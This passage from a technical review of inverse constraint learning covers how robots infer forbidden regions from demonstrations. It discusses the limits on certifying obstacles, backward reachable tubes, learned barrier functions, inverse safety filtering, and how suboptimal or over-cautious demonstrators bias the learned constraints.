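A lower-cost trajectory shows only that at least one of its states is forbidden. To certify that a state $x$ is forbidden, the learner therefore needs a trajectory on which $x$ is the only state that no demonstration has visited. Combining several trajectories doesn't help, since a constraint that permits $x$ and forbids every other unvisited state would explain all of them. On the trajectory that certifies $x$, the states just before and after $x$ appear in demonstrations and so must be safe, which puts $x$ at most one step from the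 boundary.

If a square obstacle is 10 metres wide and a robot's steps are at most 0.5 metres long, the learner cannot certify any part of the obstacle more than 0.5 metres from its boundary. That part is a square 9 metres wide, so the learner can certify at most 100 − 81 = 19 of the 100 square metres. With steps of at most 0.25 metres, the limit falls to just under 10 square metres. In continuous time, the learner can certify at most the boundary, which has no area.

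A learner that records a continuous path at widely spaced points can certify states deeper inside the obstacle, but only with the padded guarantee of the car experiment. On an aligned grid, certifying a state also certifies the rest of its cell.

The learner can rarely certify the whole outer shell. If it could, an uncertified interior would not matter much, because no single step would carry the robot across the shell, so a planner that avoided the shell could never reach the interior.

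### Straight edges, corners and what the demonstrator wants

When the cost is path length, no demonstration can certify a state $x$ that lies just inside a straight edge of the square, at least 0.5 metres along the edge from either corner. If $x$ is the only forbidden state on a trajectory, the states before and after it both lie outside the same edge. The point halfway between them is then also safe, the robot can reach it, and going through it is no longer than going through $x$. An optimal demonstration is no longer than this safe route, so the trajectory through $x$ cannot be shorter than the demonstration, as it would have to be to certify $x$.

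The same argument works when the cost is the sum of the squared step lengths, as in the test with the U-shaped obstacle. For the 10-metre square, it rules out everything except a 0.5-metre square at each corner, so the limit falls from 19 square metres to 1.

Corners are more informative. Suppose the obstacle's lower left corner is at (0, 0) and the robot goes from (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0) in two steps. If the boundary counts as safe, the only safe route goes through the corner. Any point less than 0.5 metres from both the start and the goal would give a shorter route, so the learner can certify all such points as unsafe. They form a lens of about 0.14 square metres that reaches almost 0.5 metres into the obstacle, so the theorem's limit is nearly exact here.

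A different objective can also reveal the straight edges. Suppose a drone has to film something one metre inside an edge, and it minimizes its total distance from that point over all steps. It will hover at the boundary, as close to the point as it can get. Moving it up to 0.5 metres inwards for a single step would reduce the total, so the learner can certify states to the full depth of the shell. Filming different points would cover the rest of the edge. Demonstrators with different aims can reveal parts of a constraint that any number of shortest paths would miss.

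The robot's dynamics also limit what the learner can infer. If the robot must travel 5 metres in exactly ten steps of at most 0.5 metres, it has to go straight at full speed. With no other trajectory to compare with the demonstration, the learner learns only that the demonstrated states are safe. Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can find lower-cost trajectories only if the dynamics allow at least one state to differ from the demonstration.

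Alternative trajectories may be hard to find even when they exist. In the car experiment, the method certified less of the obstacle's lower part because, for most of the starts and goals, few trajectories the car could follow went through it. More demonstrations reduced this gap, but they cannot help with a straight edge when the cost is path length.

### How a known shape removes the limit

In the journal version, Chou and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for constraints of known shape. The learner can certify a state as unsafe only if every shape in the family that fits the demonstrations and covers the outer shell also covers that state. A single box that covers the shell also covers the middle, so the limit no longer excludes any part of the obstacle from certification.

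In the example of the 10-metre square, two demonstrations, one around the corner at (0, 0) and one around the opposite corner at (10, 10), are then enough for the learner to label every point in the plane correctly. They directly certify only about 0.29 square metres, but the box has to cover forbidden points arbitrarily close to both corners, so it must cover the whole square. It cannot be larger, because it would then contain demonstrated states such as (0, 0.5).

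A thousand more trips around the first corner could not replace the one trip around the second. Similarly, CoCoRL needs demonstrators whose behavior lies at different corners of the safe set.

Chou and colleagues repeated their experiment with the U-shaped obstacle to test whether knowing the shape helps. When the learner assumed that the obstacle consisted of three boxes, it recovered the obstacle exactly from six of the original eleven demonstrations. On the grid, parts near the long edges had remained uncertified even with all eleven.

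### What local optimality gives up

The theorems so far assume that demonstrations are globally optimal, whereas the KKT method assumes only local optimality. Chou and colleagues call an unsafe state locally learnable if the KKT method could certify it from some set of locally optimal demonstrations, possibly an infinite one. They call it globally learnable if the sampling method could certify it from globally optimal demonstrations and their lower-cost alternatives. They prove that every locally learnable state is also globally learnable.

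The proof compares the constraints that remain possible under the two assumptions. A globally optimal trajectory is also locally optimal, so it satisfies the KKT conditions. It must also have no cheaper safe alternative anywhere, which rules out further constraints:

$$F_{\text{global}}\subseteq F_{\text{local}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad G_{\neg s}(F_{\text{local}})\subseteq G_{\neg s}(F_{\text{global}}).$$

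In this argument, both methods use the same globally optimal demonstrations. But the definition of local learnability also allows demonstrations that are only locally optimal, such as a path that goes the long way round a building, and the proof doesn't cover evidence found only in those demonstrations. This may not matter if tasks can start and end anywhere, because a short stretch of the longer path is often the best route between its endpoints.

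The local method can miss forbidden points, as an earlier example shows. A robot went from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps through (1, 1), and global optimality implied that every point it could have used within distance 1 of (1, 0) was forbidden. If its route is only locally optimal, a horizontal wall of zero thickness at height 1 is enough to explain it, because any small change that lowers the cost would move the middle point down into the wall. Everything below the wall could be free.

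Chou and colleagues found the same problem with two demonstrations around a box. The global method certified part of the box as unsafe, while the local method certified no area as safe or unsafe, because one flat wall could explain both demonstrations. In a second example, it would take two flat walls to explain the demonstrations. The learner knew there was only one box, which ruled out this explanation, and the local method recovered the box exactly.

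### Why the local method certified more in practice

The global method's theoretical advantage assumes that the learner has every lower-cost trajectory. With complicated systems, the learner has only a small sample of them, and the KKT method can then certify more than the global method.

Chou and colleagues had people guide a robot bartender's arm in virtual reality. The arm had to deliver drinks without spilling them, hitting the furniture or making sweeping movements that the customer might find aggressive. From five demonstrations, the learner had to find 15 numbers, including the positions of the bar top and the cabinet and the limits on the hand's tilt.

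The KKT method labelled every state correctly. The sampling method learned the tilt limits fairly well, but it didn't learn that the bar top and the cabinet were off limits. Both methods tracked 18 points on the arm to check for collisions, which multiplied the number of variables in the sampling method's integer program by 18 and limited the number of trajectories it could use. Poor samples had also limited its performance in the quadrotor experiment.

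The human demonstrations in the bartender example were only approximately locally optimal, and Chou and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that case. The result therefore doesn't show that the KKT certificates are always correct for such demonstrations.

### Rules that no task puts to the test

Suppose a hospital robot learns from porters who carry meals between the kitchen and the wards. An isolation room at the end of a side corridor is closed to them, but none of their routes would be shorter through it, so the closure never changes what they do. The sampling method therefore finds no lower-cost trajectory through the room, and the room's multiplier in the KKT conditions is always zero. If someone later sends the robot there, its behavior depends on the kind of estimate it uses.

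| The robot relies on | Status of the room | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guaranteed-safe set | Not certified as safe | No certified route |
| The guaranteed-unsafe set | Not certified as unsafe | The robot may enter |
| The smallest constraint that fits | Permitted | The robot may enter |

The first row holds only if the learner allows for enough separate forbidden areas, as the earlier example with a second obstacle showed.

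Safe states are in one respect easier to certify than unsafe ones. Chou and colleagues note that every safe state has an optimal demonstration passing through it, which certifies the state as safe. Enough demonstrations could therefore certify every safe cell on a grid, but the middle of a large obstacle would still be undetermined.

Covering the free floor can take many demonstrations. If the 10-metre square is in a 20-by-20-metre hall divided into cells 0.1 metres wide, the free floor has 30,000 cells. With 20 recorded positions per demonstration, covering it takes at least 1,500 demonstrations. With far fewer, the guaranteed-safe set is still correct but leaves out much of the floor.

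ICRL usually takes the approach in the table's last row. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* points out that its aim is to find a policy that makes the demonstrated behaviour likely, not to reveal the underlying constraints. A constraint that doesn't affect this behaviour is therefore irrelevant to that aim, but it could matter in the next task.

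*Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) gives a more formal treatment. It defines the set of cost functions that explain an expert's policy with as few violations as possible. It classifies an action by the reward the agent would earn from taking that action once and then following the expert's policy.

| Does the expert take the action? | Would it earn more than the expert's policy? | Classification |
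|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not relevant | Consistent with the expert |
| No | Yes | Violates the constraint |
| No | No | Not a violation |

The definition in the last row treats an action that is both forbidden and unrewarding as permitted, even when the learner knows the expert's policy and the dynamics perfectly. Yue and colleagues saw this in two of their four gridworlds, where the learned constraint never fully matched the true one. The missing prohibitions did not affect the expert's best behaviour.

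### Exploring to learn the constraint

Yue and colleagues mainly ask how many samples a learner needs when it starts without a model of its environment. The learner explores, and in each state it visits, it observes what happens next and what the expert would do. This is a much richer source than a fixed set of recordings, because an expert has to be available wherever the learner goes. Their analysis covers hard constraints, and soft ones only if the expert never randomises, so it excludes CMDPs in which every optimal policy randomises.

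Their first algorithm, BEAR, replaces the task reward with a measure of how uncertain the estimated cost of each action is, so the agent seeks out what it knows least about. With high probability, it reaches accuracy $\varepsilon$ after a number of samples that grows no faster than

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,n_s n_a}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\gamma C\left(\dfrac{(3+\gamma)R}{\Delta}+1-\gamma\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

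ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $n_s$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $R$ and $C$ are the largest reward and cost per step. The quantity $\Delta$ is the smallest nonzero difference in total reward between taking some action once and following the expert throughout. (If $\sqrt2\,C$ is larger than $\sigma$, it takes its place.) Accuracy $\varepsilon$ means that for every cost function in the true set there is one in the estimated set whose predicted total costs under optimal policies differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and vice versa.

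For a grid with 100 cells and four moves, with $\gamma=0.9$, $R=C=1$, $\Delta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the formula gives about 500 billion samples. An $\varepsilon$ of 1 is a fairly loose target, since it is a tenth of the largest possible total cost. The formula gives an upper limit, and the number actually needed may be far lower. Yue and colleagues leave proving the minimum number to future work.

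Halving $\Delta$ roughly quadruples the bound, so a rule that the expert has only a slight incentive to break can take a very large number of samples to detect. If the expert has no incentive to break a rule, that rule is not in the set that the algorithm estimates, and more samples cannot reveal it.

The second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that might turn out to be optimal. Its bound is the smaller of BEAR's and

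$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(6\varepsilon'+b)^2\,n_s n_a}{a_{\min}^2\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the accuracy one round earlier, $b$ is the constraint's threshold, and $a_{\min}$ is the smallest gap in total cost between an action and the best one. (As printed, the minimum includes the best action itself, whose gap is zero. That would make the expression infinite, so presumably it should cover only the other actions.) In the gridworld tests, PCSE needed the fewest samples of six exploration strategies, which included random exploration and BEAR.

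### What exploration costs in violations

Neither algorithm keeps the agent safe while it explores. BEAR has no term that discourages violations, so it sends the agent into a forbidden state whenever the costs there are uncertain enough. PCSE favours policies with high rewards, because undiscovered constraints are most likely to lie where the reward is high.

PCSE limits the estimated cost of exploration, but only loosely. At accuracy $\varepsilon_k$, a policy's cost may exceed the estimated optimum by up to $4\varepsilon_k+b$. The algorithm starts with $\varepsilon_0=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 in the grid example, so the initial allowance is at least 40. Since no policy can have a total cost above 10, the limit cannot exclude any policy until $\varepsilon_k$ falls below 2.5.

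Yue and colleagues show that the costs of the learned policies approach the expert's as training progresses, but their main results don't count the violations that the agent commits while exploring. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but a physical robot would be learning by trial and error, which demonstrations are supposed to avoid.

### Asking for better demonstrations

Choosing which tasks the demonstrator performs is a safer way to improve coverage. It also saves computation, because Chou and colleagues' KKT program grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, including those that add no information.

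Qiu and colleagues draw several possible constraints from their Gaussian process to decide which demonstration to request next. Unlike some earlier active methods, theirs doesn't need examples of violations. The demonstrator takes the risk of going near the boundary, but presumably knows where the boundary is.

In the hospital example, the learner would have to choose a task in which entering the isolation room is useful. If the room had a second door, the learner could request a delivery whose shortest route went through the room, and the porter's detour would be evidence that the room is closed. A room with only one door is never on the way to anywhere else, so the learner would have to request a delivery to the room itself, which no porter could complete without breaking the rule. The porter's refusal would show that the room is closed, but these methods learn only from completed demonstrations,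 so someone would have to add the prohibition by hand.

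## Why the learned region depends on the demonstrator's dynamics

Even if demonstrations cover an area thoroughly, the states they leave out aren't necessarily forbidden. A driver who never hits a wall will also never be 10 metres from it and heading towards it at 20 m/s, because the car couldn't stop in time. No rule bans that state, but it is missing from the demonstrations, as the collision is. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner that relies on which states the demonstrators visit will recover a region containing both the forbidden states and those from which the demonstrator couldn't avoid them. The size of this region depends on how well the demonstrator's vehicle can brake and steer.

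### The failure set and the tube

The failure set $\mathcal F$, which earlier sections called the true unsafe set, contains the states that actually break the rule, such as touching the wall. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a system outside this set may still be bound to enter it, because of its dynamics, the limits of its motors or outside disturbances. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the backward reachable tube of $\mathcal F$ as the set of all states from which no choice of controls can prevent failure under the worst possible disturbance.

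A car with speed $v$ and maximum deceleration $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ metres to stop. The tube therefore contains all the states in which the car is heading for a wall at distance $d<v^2/2a$. The table shows how far the tube extends from the wall.

| Speed | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 50 m | 25 m | 20 m |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | 6.25 m | 5 m |

Most systems have no such formula. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, instead computes a value $V(s)$ for each state that measures how close the system will come to failure if it uses its best controls against the worst disturbance. The tube is the set of states where $V$ is negative. For the car, $V=d-v^2/2a$.

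### Why the demonstrations look the same

Qadri and colleagues first compare a demonstrator who avoids only the failure set with one who avoids the whole tube. A policy that avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, which lies inside it, and a policy that avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, because entering the tube leads to failure. Both demonstrators therefore choose from the same policies and will pick the same best one, whatever reward they share. We can't tell from their demonstrations which set they were avoiding.

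This argument needs two conditions that the proof assumes. Demonstrators must behave as if the worst disturbance could occur, because otherwise they may pass through states that only a strong gust would make fatal. The task must also last long enough for failure to happen. If a recording ends when the demonstrator is 10 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s, the demonstrator has entered the tube but has not reached the wall.

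The main theorem concerns what the learner returns. The learner starts with no constraint and trains a policy that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so the policy visits every state with some probability. It then trains a classifier to distinguish this policy's states from the expert's. If $\rho$ measures how often a policy visits a state, the best classifier gives each state the score

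$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}.$$

Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero and the score is infinite. Qadri and colleagues assume that the expert also acts with some randomness and so visits every state outside the tube. The scores there are finite, so the tube is exactly the set of states with infinite scores.

Like Kim and colleagues' game with a single task, this classifier forbids every state the expert never visited, so it recovers the tube only if the expert visits every state outside it. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is hard to guarantee in practice. With several tasks, it is enough for all the demonstrations together to cover the states outside the tube. If they don't, the learned region is the tube plus the states they missed.

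### The experiment with two cars

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1. Each car's state was its position and heading, and its forward speed was 0.6 plus an adjustment. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and the other car by up to 0.7. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis, or about 0.85 diagonally.

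The agile car's tube is hardly larger than the obstacle because the car can reverse at 0.9, faster than the disturbance can push it forwards. The other car can reverse at only 0.1, so its tube is larger. If it gets too close while facing the obstacle, the disturbance can push it in before it has time to turn away.

Qadri and colleagues computed the true tubes on a grid of 8 million cells, then trained constraints with Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, using about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals for each car. In the plots, each car's learned region resembles that car's true tube, and the less agile car's region is larger. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in coverage. More tasks would have helped, but training a policy for each takes a lot of computation.

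The evidence is mostly visual. Qadri and colleagues also plot accuracy, precision and recall, averaged over three training runs, but according to the caption, these scores compare the learned region with the failure set. If so, high scores for the less agile car would be evidence against the claim that its learned region is the tube.

The agile car's result may explain why earlier researchers seemed to recover the obstacle itself. According to Qadri and colleagues, experiments in this field often use agile systems, for which the two sets are almost the same.

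### Using a region learned from another system

Suppose a learner has recovered the tube of the car that brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s, this tube extends 25 metres from the wall. Other cars drive freely until they reach its edge, then brake as hard as they can.

| Maximum deceleration | Distance needed | Result of braking at 25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 50 m | Hits the wall at about 14 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | Stops just at the wall |
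| 10 m/s² | 20 m | Stops 5 m short |

The same estimate is therefore conservative for the car with the best brakes and dangerous for the one with the worst.

The weaker car can still use the learned region to stay safe if its planner has a model of the car's brakes and keeps the whole route outside the region. At 20 m/s and 30 metres from the wall, the car is still outside the region but can no longer avoid entering it. The planner therefore has to start braking 50 metres from the wall, which is exactly the distance it would use if it were given only the wall's position.

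Qadri and colleagues analyse this second use mathematically but do not test it experimentally. They find that a region learned from a very agile system does no harm on a less agile one, whereas a region learned from a less agile system makes an agile one too cautious and can even leave it with no permitted plan. For example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 20 m/s when it is 40 metres from the wall, but it is then inside the region learned from a car that needs 50 metres to stop.

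They also claim that a region learned from a moderately agile system makes a less agile one too cautious, but this doesn't follow from their assumption that the moderately agile system's tube lies inside the less agile one's. If the less agile system starts outside its own tube, it can stay outside it, and it then avoids the smaller tube too without any extra caution. For example, the borrowed region made the car that brakes at 4 m/s² brake at 50 metres and no earlier.

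A plan that stays inside Chou and colleagues' guaranteed-safe set avoids the failure set whichever robot carries it out. But some robots may be unable to recover from a state in that set. A demonstration may show that one car can safely be 30 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, but a car with weaker brakes would crash from there. CoCoRL's inferred limits likewise carried over to new dynamics only because it computed a new policy for those dynamics.

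Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by learning a region from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all the regions contain. For the cars in the table, this would give the 20-metre region of the car with the best brakes, so the result closely approximates the wall only if at least one system is very agile. Permissive errors also accumulate, because the intersection excludes a forbidden state if any learned region omits it.

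They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If a learner records only position, cars parked right up to the wall show that every position in front of it is safe, and the learned region shrinks to the wall. This constraint transfers to other cars, but each car's planner then has to calculate that car's braking distance.

### Methods that model the dynamics

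Chou and colleagues' methods include the demonstrator's dynamics in the inference, which lets them distinguish the effect of the wall from the effect of the brakes' limits. Their sampling method considers only trajectories that the car could actually follow. If a trajectory that meets the demonstrator's objective better than the demonstration did is 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, the car can't stop in time and hits the wall. The learner infers that at least one state on this trajectory is forbidden, but that state could be the collision itself. On a grid of positions and speeds, the state 10 metres from the wall at 20 m/s therefore remains undetermined unless a demonstration visits it. In their method based on the KKT conditions, the brakes' limits are known constraints with their own multipliers, so the learner doesn't have to explain early braking by a larger obstacle.

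This separation works only if the learner's model of the demonstrator's dynamics is correct. Suppose a driver in a hurry brakes at 4 m/s², the car's limit, but the learner's model allows 8 m/s². The braking then looks suboptimal wherever the learner places the wall.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches directly in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. The table shows two of their KKT estimates from earlier beside estimates from a version of ICSDICE, which relies on how often states occur in the recordings. The limit is the lowest horizontal position allowed.

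| Robot | True limit | KKT conditions | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

ICSDICE's estimate is too strict for the first robot and too loose for the second. A tube could explain the strict estimate, because a robot running towards the limit may be unable to stop in time. It can't explain the loose estimate, because a tube always contains the whole failure set. Other errors must also be involved.

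A method that models the dynamics can still fail to separate the two sets. On HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues' CF-KKT kept imagined 24-step alternatives, none of which broke the limit at the first step and 83% of which broke it at the last. The training loss averages over all the steps, so the method can also learn to treat states leading up to the violation as unsafe, including some from which the robot could still have turned back.

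### Barrier functions trained from inferred constraints

For some purposes, the tube is more useful than the failure set. Yang and Sibai use it in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* to build safety filters, which correct a controller's actions when they would lead to failure.

A control barrier function $B$ is zero or positive in a region where the system can remain, and negative outside it. In every state, some available control must satisfy $\dot B+\alpha(B)\ge0$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Under such a control, $B$ can decrease while it is positive but not when it is zero.

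For the car that brakes at 8 m/s², $B=d-v^2/16$ works as a barrier function because full braking at the edge of the region keeps $B$ at zero. The distance $d$ alone doesn't work, since a car that reaches the wall while still moving can't keep $d$ from falling below zero. Someone training a barrier function therefore needs examples of states in the tube, even if they already know where the wall is.

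Yang and Sibai's learner takes as input the dynamics and a reference controller that pursues the goal but ignores safety. It infers a constraint by comparing the expert's states with those that a filtered version of this controller visits. It then simulates the unfiltered controller and uses the inferred constraint to label each state as safe or unsafe. Finally, it trains a neural network to be positive on the safe states, be negative on the unsafe ones, and satisfy the barrier condition on safe transitions.

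The table compares this method with one trained on the true labels and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the outermost demonstrated states as unsafe. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, then the percentage that reached the goal.

| System | Inferred labels | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot that can stop at once | 0 / 80.6 | 0 / 86.2 | 0 / 9.8 |
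| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 | 5.0 / 95.0 |
| Dubins car | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 6.4 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 | 75.0 / 0 |

The inferred labels are nearly as good as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but not for the quadrotor. Part of that gap comes from a shortcut Yang and Sibai took to save time. They trained the barrier function only in the last round, and until then chose safe controls from a coarse grid. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor's collision rate fell to 9.3% and its success rate rose to 87.6%.

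A true barrier function guarantees safety only if its condition holds throughout the region. Training enforces the condition only at sampled states, so these filters have no such guarantee. The results also depend heavily on the score above which a state counts as unsafe. Yang and Sibai used thresholds from 0.3 to 0.6 and recommend choosing the best one on validation data. But measuring collisions requires knowing the failure set, and a user who needs to infer the constraint doesn't know it.

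### Inferring an obstacle from a safety filter

If a robot already runs a safety filter, its corrections can reveal the obstacle to an observer. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, apply this to robots that carry something together when only one of them knows about an obstacle. The filter changes the robot's intended action as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition for discrete steps,

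$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),\qquad h(s)=\|s-\theta\|^2-r^2,$$

where $s$ is the robot's position, $\theta$ is the centre of the obstacle, $r$ is its safety radius and $\gamma$ limits how quickly $h$ may fall.

Suppose $r=1$, $\gamma=0.5$ and each action is a step in metres. At 7 metres from the centre, $h$ is 48. It must still be at least 24 after the next step, so the robot has to stay at least 5 metres away. The robot intended to advance 3 metres, but the filter shortens the step to 2. By the KKT conditions, the correction points directly away from the obstacle, which gives the observer the direction. The distance $D$ after the step must satisfy

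$$D^2-1=0.5\left((D+2)^2-1\right),$$

and the only positive solution is 5.

This recovers the obstacle itself, so a robot with different dynamics can use the result in its own filter. But the observer has to know the intended action, the dynamics, the obstacle's shape and radius, and $\gamma$. If the observer wrongly believes $\gamma$ is 0.2, it will infer from the same correction that the obstacle is 17 metres away instead of 5.

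In 100 simulated runs with two robots and two or three obstacles, the method found 90% of the obstacles, with an average of 0.1 collisions per run. When the filter only required $h\ge0$, the method found 19%, with an average of 5.6 collisions per run. That filter intervened so late that the other robot had often already hit the obstacle.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that the whole team stays safe if the robot that knows about the obstacle keeps an extra distance from it. If the obstacle has a safety radius of 1 metre and the robots are at most 2.2 metres apart, the informed robot stays 3.2 metres from the obstacle's centre, which keeps its partner at least 1 metre from the centre. This protects the partner even before it has inferred anything, so the guarantee depends little on the inference.

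The inference is also less certain when the robots have to correct their actions to keep their formation, because there is then one more unknown than there are equations. Nguyen and colleagues prove that their solver converges, but not that it converges to the true obstacle. In their test, it found the right position from most starting guesses.

They also tested the method on two four-legged robots joined by a rope. The rear robot knew about the obstacles, and the front one inferred them in time to avoid a round object and pass through a gap between two walls. Motion-capture cameras tracked both robots, and each could observe the other's filtered actions directly.

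## Suboptimal, over-cautious and unsafe demonstrators

A safety filter that follows an exact formula is an unusually reliable demonstrator. People take longer routes than necessary, keep further from danger than they have to, and sometimes break the safety rule. These faults affect the inference in different ways, because a learner infers both that the demonstrator's actions are safe and that any more efficient path the demonstrator passed up is unsafe.

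| Demonstrator | Are the demonstrated states safe? | Are the cheaper paths unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe but inefficient | Yes | Not always |
| Keeps an unnecessary distance | Yes | Not those through the extra space |
| Breaks the rule to save effort | No | Yes |

An example explains the bottom right entry. Suppose a courier cuts across a forbidden lawn, and this path has a lower cost than any permitted route. Any path with an even lower cost must also be forbidden, so the learner is still correct to infer that lower-cost paths are forbidden. The harm comes from the learner treating the lawn as safe.

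Methods that use only the demonstrated behaviour, such as CoCoRL's convex hull, tolerate inefficiency and excess caution but not constraint violations. Methods that also use more efficient paths the demonstrator did not take can learn more about the constraints from each demonstration, but they require knowing how efficient the demonstrator was.

### How much inefficiency to allow for

Let $\hat\xi$ be a demonstration and $c^*$ the cost of the best safe solution to the same task. If the demonstration has suboptimality bound δ, then

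$$c(\hat\xi)\le(1+\delta)\,c^*\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c^*\ge\frac{c(\hat\xi)}{1+\delta}.$$

Every safe path has a cost of at least $c(\hat\xi)/(1+\delta)$, so any path with a lower cost must be unsafe, while a path with a higher cost might be safe.

Suppose a demonstration has a cost of 12, and the demonstrator passed up a path with a cost of 11. With δ = 0.2 the threshold is 10, so the learner leaves the path unlabeled. With δ = 0.05 the threshold is 11.43, so the learner labels the path unsafe. If the path was safe, that label is false and the bound of 0.05 was too small, because the demonstration's cost was at least 9% higher than that of the best safe path.

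The learner can't work out a useful δ from the demonstration alone. It can calculate $c_{\text{free}}$, the cost of the best path ignoring the unknown constraint. The best safe path costs at least that much, so $\delta=c(\hat\xi)/c_{\text{free}}-1$ is a valid bound. But this δ sets the threshold at exactly $c_{\text{free}}$, and no path costs less than that. A smaller δ has to come from outside knowledge of how well the demonstrator performs.

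### Probabilities instead of a threshold

Chou and colleagues (2018) point out that a large δ can leave the learner with very little evidence. As an alternative, they let each cheaper path be unsafe with some probability. They tested this on people who steered a simulated car around a box and between trees. For a demonstration of cost $c$, the learner treated any path that cost less than $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe. A path with a cost $c'$ between $0.9c$ and $c$ was unsafe with probability

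$$p=1-\frac{c'-0.9c}{0.1c}.$$

This is the probability that the best safe path costs more than $c'$, if its cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between $0.9c$ and $c$. In the example above, the path that costs 11 would be unsafe with probability 0.83.

The learner then gives each grid cell a probability of being unsafe, and requires the probabilities along the path to add up to at least $p$. Their sum is the expected number of unsafe cells on the path, which can't be below $p$ because an unsafe path has at least one such cell. If the path crosses five unvisited cells, for example, each could have a probability of 0.17. A preference for smooth maps determines how the total is divided among them.

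Chou and colleagues expected the method to have a large error on these recordings because some labels would be wrong. The method still treats paths below $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe, which amounts to assuming a suboptimality bound of 0.11. If someone drove a route 20% longer than necessary, some of the labels it treats as certain would be false.

Chou and colleagues nevertheless state that the certified cells lie inside the true unsafe set padded by a margin. The longest recording lasted 19.1 seconds, so at a speed of 1 the margin is 19.1 units. The proof also requires every path labelled unsafe to contain a real violation, but under the 0.9 rule this is only an assumption.

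### How a false "unsafe" creates a false "safe"

On a grid where any set of cells could be forbidden, a false "unsafe" label does no harm beyond making a robot too careful, but it can do other harm when the learner knows the constraint's shape.

Suppose a pump vibrates dangerously in one band of speeds. The learner knows that the band is 2 units wide but not where it is. An operator runs the pump at speed 4, at a cost of 12, although speed 3 would have cost 11. With δ = 0.05, the learner labels speed 3 unsafe. Any band of width 2 that contains 3 lies between 1 and 5, so the learner certifies speed 6 as safe.

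If the true band runs from 5.5 to 7.5, speed 6 is unsafe. Speed 3 was safe, but the operator hadn't chosen the cheapest setting. Falsely labelling speed 3 unsafe removed the true band from the set of consistent constraints, and the guarantee depends on the true constraint being in that set. With δ = 0.2, the learner would have left speed 3 unlabelled and speed 6 undetermined.

On a grid of speeds with no assumption about the band's width, the same false label causes speed 3 to be certified as unsafe but does not affect speed 6. Only speed 4, which the operator used, is guaranteed safe. Errors in δ therefore do not affect a planner that stays within visited cells, though it has far fewer options.

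A learner that assumes a shape may not notice if the assumption is wrong. The evidence stays consistent with a band unless someone later runs the pump at speed 3, in which case no band fits all the evidence and the program has no solution.

### When the demonstrator keeps an unnecessary distance

A driver whose car needs 25 metres to stop must brake at least 25 metres from a wall, and the backward reachable tube of Qadri and colleagues accounts for that distance. The problem here is the over-cautious driver, who brakes at 40 metres when braking at 25 would have been safe.

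Extra clearance is hard to detect from a demonstration's cost because it often raises the cost only slightly. Suppose a robot must travel from (0, 0) to (8, 0), and a fence crosses the straight route at its midpoint and ends 1.5 metres above it. The shortest safe path bends around the end of the fence and is 8.54 metres long. A cautious demonstrator bends at a height of 3 metres instead, which doubles the height but lengthens the path by only 17%, to 10 metres.

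| Assumed δ | Threshold | Bends labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.52 m | Below 2.58 m |
| 0.10 | 9.09 m | Below 2.16 m |
| 0.18 | 8.47 m | Below 1.40 m |
| 0.25 | 8.00 m | None |

The inference is both correct and informative only when δ is between 0.17 and 0.25. A δ below 0.17 places the fence in free space, and a δ of 0.25 or more gives no evidence of a fence.

The KKT method has no δ to set and assumes that demonstrations are locally optimal. A lower bend would have shortened the path, so the method places the end of the fence at exactly 3 metres. For a fence with one unknown end, this error only makes the robot take a detour.

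With the pump, the same kind of error is dangerous. Suppose the operator wants the highest possible speed and can't cross the band. The band starts at 5.5, but the operator stops at 4 to be careful. The KKT learner infers that the band starts at 4 and therefore ends at 6, so it certifies speeds from 6 upwards as safe, even though speeds from 6 to 7.5 are forbidden.

More demonstrations correct this only if some demonstrators go closer. If everyone habitually stops at 4, their demonstrations agree and seem to confirm the wrong limit.

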